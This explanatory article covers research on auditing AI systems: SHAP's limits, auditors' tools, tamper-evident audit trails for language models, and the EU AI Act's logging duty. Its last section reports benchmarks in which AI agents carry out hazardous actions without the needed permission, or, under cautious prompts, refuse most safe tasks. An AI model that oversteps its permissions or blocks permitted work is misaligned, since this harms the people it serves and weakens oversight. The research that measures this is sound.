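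It is difficult to decide what the method should assume about inputs it has not yet revealed. Suppose a lending model uses only income, its average score is 50, and an applicant's income earns a score of 70. People in the applicant's postcode are richer than average and score 60. One version of the method fills in missing inputs with values typical of similar people. If it reveals the postcode first, the expected score rises by 10 points, and income then adds another 10. If it reveals income first, income adds 20 and the postcode adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, income gets 15 points and the postcode gets 5, although the model never uses the postcode.

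Another version fills in missing inputs without accounting for how inputs are related. It gives income all 20 points, but when many inputs are related, it can rely on predictions for people who could not exist. A government auditor similarly worried that methods that alter a model's inputs might not produce "realistic combinations of features" for actual users. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood could therefore report some influence or none, depending on a technical setting. In 2020, Kumar and co-authors, including Ojewale's advisor Venkatasubramanian, described these problems and argued that fixing them requires assumptions about cause and effect. SHAP can still help an engineer find errors in a model, but its scores alone are poor evidence that a decision was fair.

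### Why auditors build their own tools

Many of the auditors wrote their own software even when free alternatives existed. A government auditor expected existing tools to complicate the work, and another participant found that open-source tools could not match a system that processed data on millions of users every day. Auditors also use different methods depending on whether they are checking a live system or reviewing past decisions.

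One internal auditor also had a political reason. Their team had built the infrastructure for testing algorithms, so nobody else in the organisation could easily go elsewhere for a more favourable answer. The auditor said that controlling the data sources and how algorithms connected to them "gives you power".

That power may be useful to an internal auditor whose managers would rather ignore a bad result. It also makes the result harder for anyone else to check, which is why other interviewees wanted open data and methods. A team can compromise by publishing its methods while keeping control of the testing system, but outsiders can then inspect the reasoning and still can't repeat the test.

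Auditors talked less often about tools for communicating results and pressing for change. They did care about what followed an audit, and one thought that designing "the consequences and penalties" should be as important as designing the audit. But the obstacles they described here were often not technical. One had seen an audited organisation block publication, and another had seen one restrict an audit's scope. The interviews therefore support only part of the paper's argument that the field should look beyond evaluation tools, because many of the auditors' most detailed requests were for better data, standards and methods, which the paper counts under evaluation.

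### Audits with the people affected

Auditors wanted to involve people affected by AI systems, because those people notice harms that outsiders miss. One participant, P20, said that anticipating different kinds of bias "requires ... diverse groups from society". But auditors also worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's time or presence to make a project look inclusive without paying them fairly or giving them influence. P17 favoured observing an algorithm over a longer period and using the findings to change how people use its results.

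Researchers have since built and tested tools for this kind of work. *WeAudit* (Deng, Claire and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets ordinary users audit generative AI. Users compare a model's outputs, look at what other users have found, and write structured reports that others can discuss and verify. Forty-five people used it over three weeks to examine Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the team also interviewed ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI. Deng and colleagues found that the system helped users notice potential harms and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on. This finding does not show that any company changed a product in response.

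Two studies at CHI 2026 asked people what such tools should do. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues ran design workshops on two health-related AI applications with people who had no AI expertise. Participants wanted to take part in audits and named effects that existing lists of AI harms leave out, but they needed help with auditing, especially measuring those effects.

Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai`i, who worried about AI misrepresenting Hawaiian culture. The educators wanted tools built around particular Hawaiian values and practices. One idea was to trace the genealogy of knowledge in a system's source materials, so a teacher could see where a claim about Hawaiian culture came from. The educators also led the researchers to see auditing as something a community does together, whereas most audit software is designed for a single expert at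 a computer.

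## From the argument for shared infrastructure to audit trails, 2024 to 2026

Ojewale and colleagues used the tool survey and the interviews to argue for a change in what the field builds. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evaluation alone does not make anyone answer for an AI system. Auditors also need independence, access to data, peer review, common standards and ways to press for change.
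2. Most tools serve evaluation, by about six to one in the authors' count.
3. Auditors improvise the rest, adapting general software or writing their own.
4. The field therefore needs shared infrastructure that someone maintains.

The argument is weakest where it moves from improvisation to shared infrastructure. Some auditors built their own tools because nothing else fitted their data, or because owning the testing system gave them influence, and a common library would not change either reason. Sharing makes more sense for resources that many auditors need and none would gain from owning, such as a place to look up past audits. Ojewale and colleagues report that all their interviewees wanted shared infrastructure, though the interview questions invited such requests.

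The authors also rely on *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 survey of practitioners. Its respondents came from a catalogue of 438 people and 189 organisations that carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work. More than 65 percent of them said accountability, defined as a commitment by the audited organisation to fix the problems within a set time, was an unmet need. This supports the claim that audits are often not binding. It is weaker support for building more tools, because tools cannot supply that commitment. Raji worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

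### What the authors recommend

A central repository, perhaps attached to a regulator's guidance, would hold tools, guidelines and procedures. Auditors could see what already exists, and developers would be less likely to duplicate it. As a first step, the team put its own list online as a database that readers can add to. A long list may not help much by itself, though. One government auditor wanted "decision support frameworks" for choosing the right tool, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend research on such frameworks.

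Tools also need upkeep. P7, a journalist, suggested giving them expiry dates so that auditors would not get inaccurate results from old software. Ojewale and his co-authors want new tools to come with long-term maintenance plans, possibly through an organisation such as the Linux Foundation, which already hosts IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ask foundations and the drafters of audit laws to set aside money for maintenance. An auditor at a startup thought funders might pay if auditors could connect a model's faults to business results, but found that hard to do with "nebulous things, like fairness and bias".

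The authors want funders and policymakers to favour open-source tools, and developers to at least publish their methods. They also suggest that laws could require companies to publish audit reports with an explanation of how the auditors worked.

Their last major recommendation is to protect auditors. Outsiders risk lawsuits, and insiders risk demotion or dismissal. Besides legal reform, the authors propose legal funds or free services for auditors who cannot afford a defence.

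### Whether auditors lack tools or power

Even if all these recommendations are right, they may miss the main problem. Audits may fail because nobody can force a company to cooperate, publish or change, as with Facebook's civil rights audit, and better software would not help with that.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports this objection with evidence from audits outside AI. Companies have compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. Auditors have struggled to get access and worked with vague standards, and companies have used nondisclosure agreements to hide findings. The paper concludes that third-party audits need a deliberately designed system around them. Practitioners in the 2022 survey seem to have wanted something similar. The Digital Government Hub's summary notes a consensus for mandatory independent audits and public disclosure of the results.

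Ojewale and colleagues partly concede the point, since they worry about treating technology as the answer. Some of their recommendations are legal, so their idea of infrastructure already meets part of the objection. But most of the recommendations would do much more to help an auditor reach and publish a finding than to make a company act on it.

Still, an audit can lead to change without legal force, as it did when the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products. Legal power also may not be enough, because a legal duty to audit can produce weak audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and investors largely drive the new audit industry, and that their routines are likely to shape what the law means in practice. Lawmakers who require audits without deciding who may perform them could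 end up with more audit washing.

Tools and legal power also depend on each other. The Ad Observer researchers had working software but could not stop Facebook from closing their accounts. A regulator with a right to a company's data would still need tools to analyse it. The objection is strongest for the stages after measurement, where a company can decline to respond, and weakest for data collection, where auditors described specific technical work they could not get done.

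Auditors have many evaluation tools, but even these can be too narrow. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, written for a July 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, criticizes single-language tools. It supports this criticism with tests in six languages, which found that language models' performance was fragile across them.

### What an audit trail records

In January 2026 Ojewale moved from surveying tools to proposing one, in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The paper addresses a problem with the models behind chatbots. When one causes harm, the organisation running it often can't establish which version was live, what data had influenced it or who had approved it.

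They illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version and settings the chatbot was using and who authorised them. In many organisations that information is scattered across developers' software, configuration files and email threads.

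Existing records cover only part of this. Model cards, which are short documents describing a model, show its state at one moment. Developers' tracking software follows training in detail but often omits who approved a change and why. An audit trail puts both kinds of information into one time-ordered record:

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | Data sources, filtering, training settings, test results | Approval to begin, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
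| Choosing a base model | Name, version, licence | Who is responsible, intended and excluded uses |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of data and prompts, test results | Approval of the data, decision that the system is ready |
| Deployment | Live version, settings, safety filters | Decision to go live, which users or places it covers |
| Operation | Usage, signs of changing performance, incidents | Who handled an incident and what they decided |

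The proposed system has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software attached to the tools developers already use create a record when, for example, a training run ends or someone changes a setting. People enter the other records themselves. An approval might authorise a dataset or a wider release, and a waiver allows a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the data's licences are in order. Each of these includes the name of the person responsible, the reason for it and what it applies to.

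The store layer keeps all these records in a log that people can add to but are not supposed to change. If a bank and its AI vendor don't want to show each other their full logs, they can publish signed references and short summaries, which let an auditor check that the two sets of records fit together without seeing the confidential contents.

In the use layer, auditors check whether anyone has altered the log, pull the records for one model or deployment, and compare versions. Because approvals and technical events share identifiers and a timeline, an auditor can see whether a release came before or after its approval and whether it stayed within the approved limits. Sectors could add their own rules, such as requiring a recorded approval before any high-risk system goes live.

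### A chain of three records

The log makes changes detectable by means of hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from some data and that serves as a digital fingerprint. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, and its own hash covers both its contents and that earlier hash:

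own hash = H(contents of this record + hash of the previous record)

The authors' software uses a standard function called SHA-256 for H and puts the word "GENESIS" where the first record would otherwise hold an earlier hash. Suppose the bank's log contains these three records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: version 2 of the chatbot passes its tests | GENESIS | a17c |
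| 2 | 5 March: risk committee approves version 2 for 5 percent of customers | a17c | 5e02 |
| 3 | 6 March: version 2 goes live for all customers | 5e02 | 9c4b |

The log shows that the bank released the chatbot to far more people than the committee had approved. After a complaint, an employee changes record 2 to say that the committee approved the chatbot for all customers. When an auditor's program recalculates the hash of record 2, it gets 1d77 instead of 5e02, so the change is visible. The employee could replace 5e02 with 1d77 in record 2, but record 3 would still contain 5e02. Correcting record 3 would change its hash too, so the employee would have to correct every later record as well.

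That protects the log against a careless edit, or against someone who can change only part of it, but not against the bank if the bank holds the only copy. The bank could change record 2, recalculate every hash after it and hand over a new chain in which everything matches. It could also delete record 3, because the first two records are a valid chain by themselves. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recheck the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but auditors can do this only if they have something outside the bank's control to compare it with.

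An outside timestamp would expose a rewritten chain. If the bank had sent the hash 9c4b to an independent service on 6 March, the service's dated copy would not match the hash at the end of the rewritten chain. Signatures from outside parties would also help, because the bank could re-sign a rewritten record with its own key but could not forge its vendor's signature. The paper describes signatures, outside timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party only as options, and the authors' software relies on the chain alone. None of these measures would reveal an event the bank never recorded or an approval that was false when written.

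### A prototype without a field test

The authors built a small open-source Python library that records training runs and the use of a live model. Managers can also enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. The library shows that developers can add this kind of log to common software with little new code. The authors call the effort modest but report no measurements of cost or delay, and adopters of the prototype must handle confidentiality themselves.

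The rest of the evidence is hypothetical. Besides the bank, the paper describes a health system whose AI assistant drafts notes for doctors. The health system's safety office finds that patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up. The authors explain how a log would show when the health system changed the assistant's templates and who approved wider use. They acknowledge that a log shows the order of events but not their causes, so the health system would still have to review patients' charts.

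Ojewale and colleagues leave for future research how people use these logs and whether having one changes an organisation's behaviour. The second question seems more important. Managers who know a regulator may read their reasons for a waiver might grant fewer waivers, or they might just write blander reasons.

The paper also acknowledges that audit trails move the burden of accountability "inward from external watchdogs to developers and deployers". This is a shift from the 2024 paper, in which outside auditors distrusted data that companies controlled. The paper leaves open who should control access to the logs and how long organisations should keep them. In Bovens's terms, a trail gives the company a better account of its conduct, but it does not create a forum that can demand the account and pass judgement on it. The best argument for the proposal is that a regulator's or court's power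 to demand records is of little use if the company never kept any.

### The European logging duty

A law could at least require companies to keep some records. The paper cites the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

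As of December 2026 that duty does not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the Act's general start date of 2 August. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Annex I).

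The EU's stated reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

Even when it applies, Article 12 will require less than Ojewale proposes. It does not mention approvals, waivers or protection against later changes. It sets a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified a match. A company could therefore comply with a technical log that does not record who authorised the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 ICML paper, interprets the law more strictly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and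 errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. Regulators may not adopt this interpretation.

### Agents that should pause

Ojewale's June 2026 work applies the demand for records to AI agents, which use software tools to take actions such as paying a bonus or deleting a database. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that common tests reward agents for finishing a task even when they lack the necessary information or permission. They propose three measures: the safety rate, which is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stops; the usability rate, which is the share of safe scenarios it completes without needless friction; and the informed-refusal rate, which is the share of its stops that name what was missing. They tested seven models on 144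 simulated scenarios from personnel and IT work, 120 hazardous and 24 safe. Cautious written instructions raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 53.3 to 83.3 percent but cut its usability rate from 79.2 to 4.2 percent. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian added checks outside the model, all seven models had safety rates of 87.5 to 90.8 percent and usability rates of 75 to 91.7 percent. They want every pause to leave a record of the blocked action, the unmet condition and what happened next, because an observer otherwise can't distinguish a justified pause from a crash. The workshop paper that won the prize at RLEval, *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, appears to be a version of the same study. Brown CS describes it as having the same authors, three metrics, seven model families and main finding, but neither source says that the two are one work.

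Twenty-four safe scenarios are too few to measure usability rates precisely, but a larger study found a similar problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's study as concurrent work, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half.
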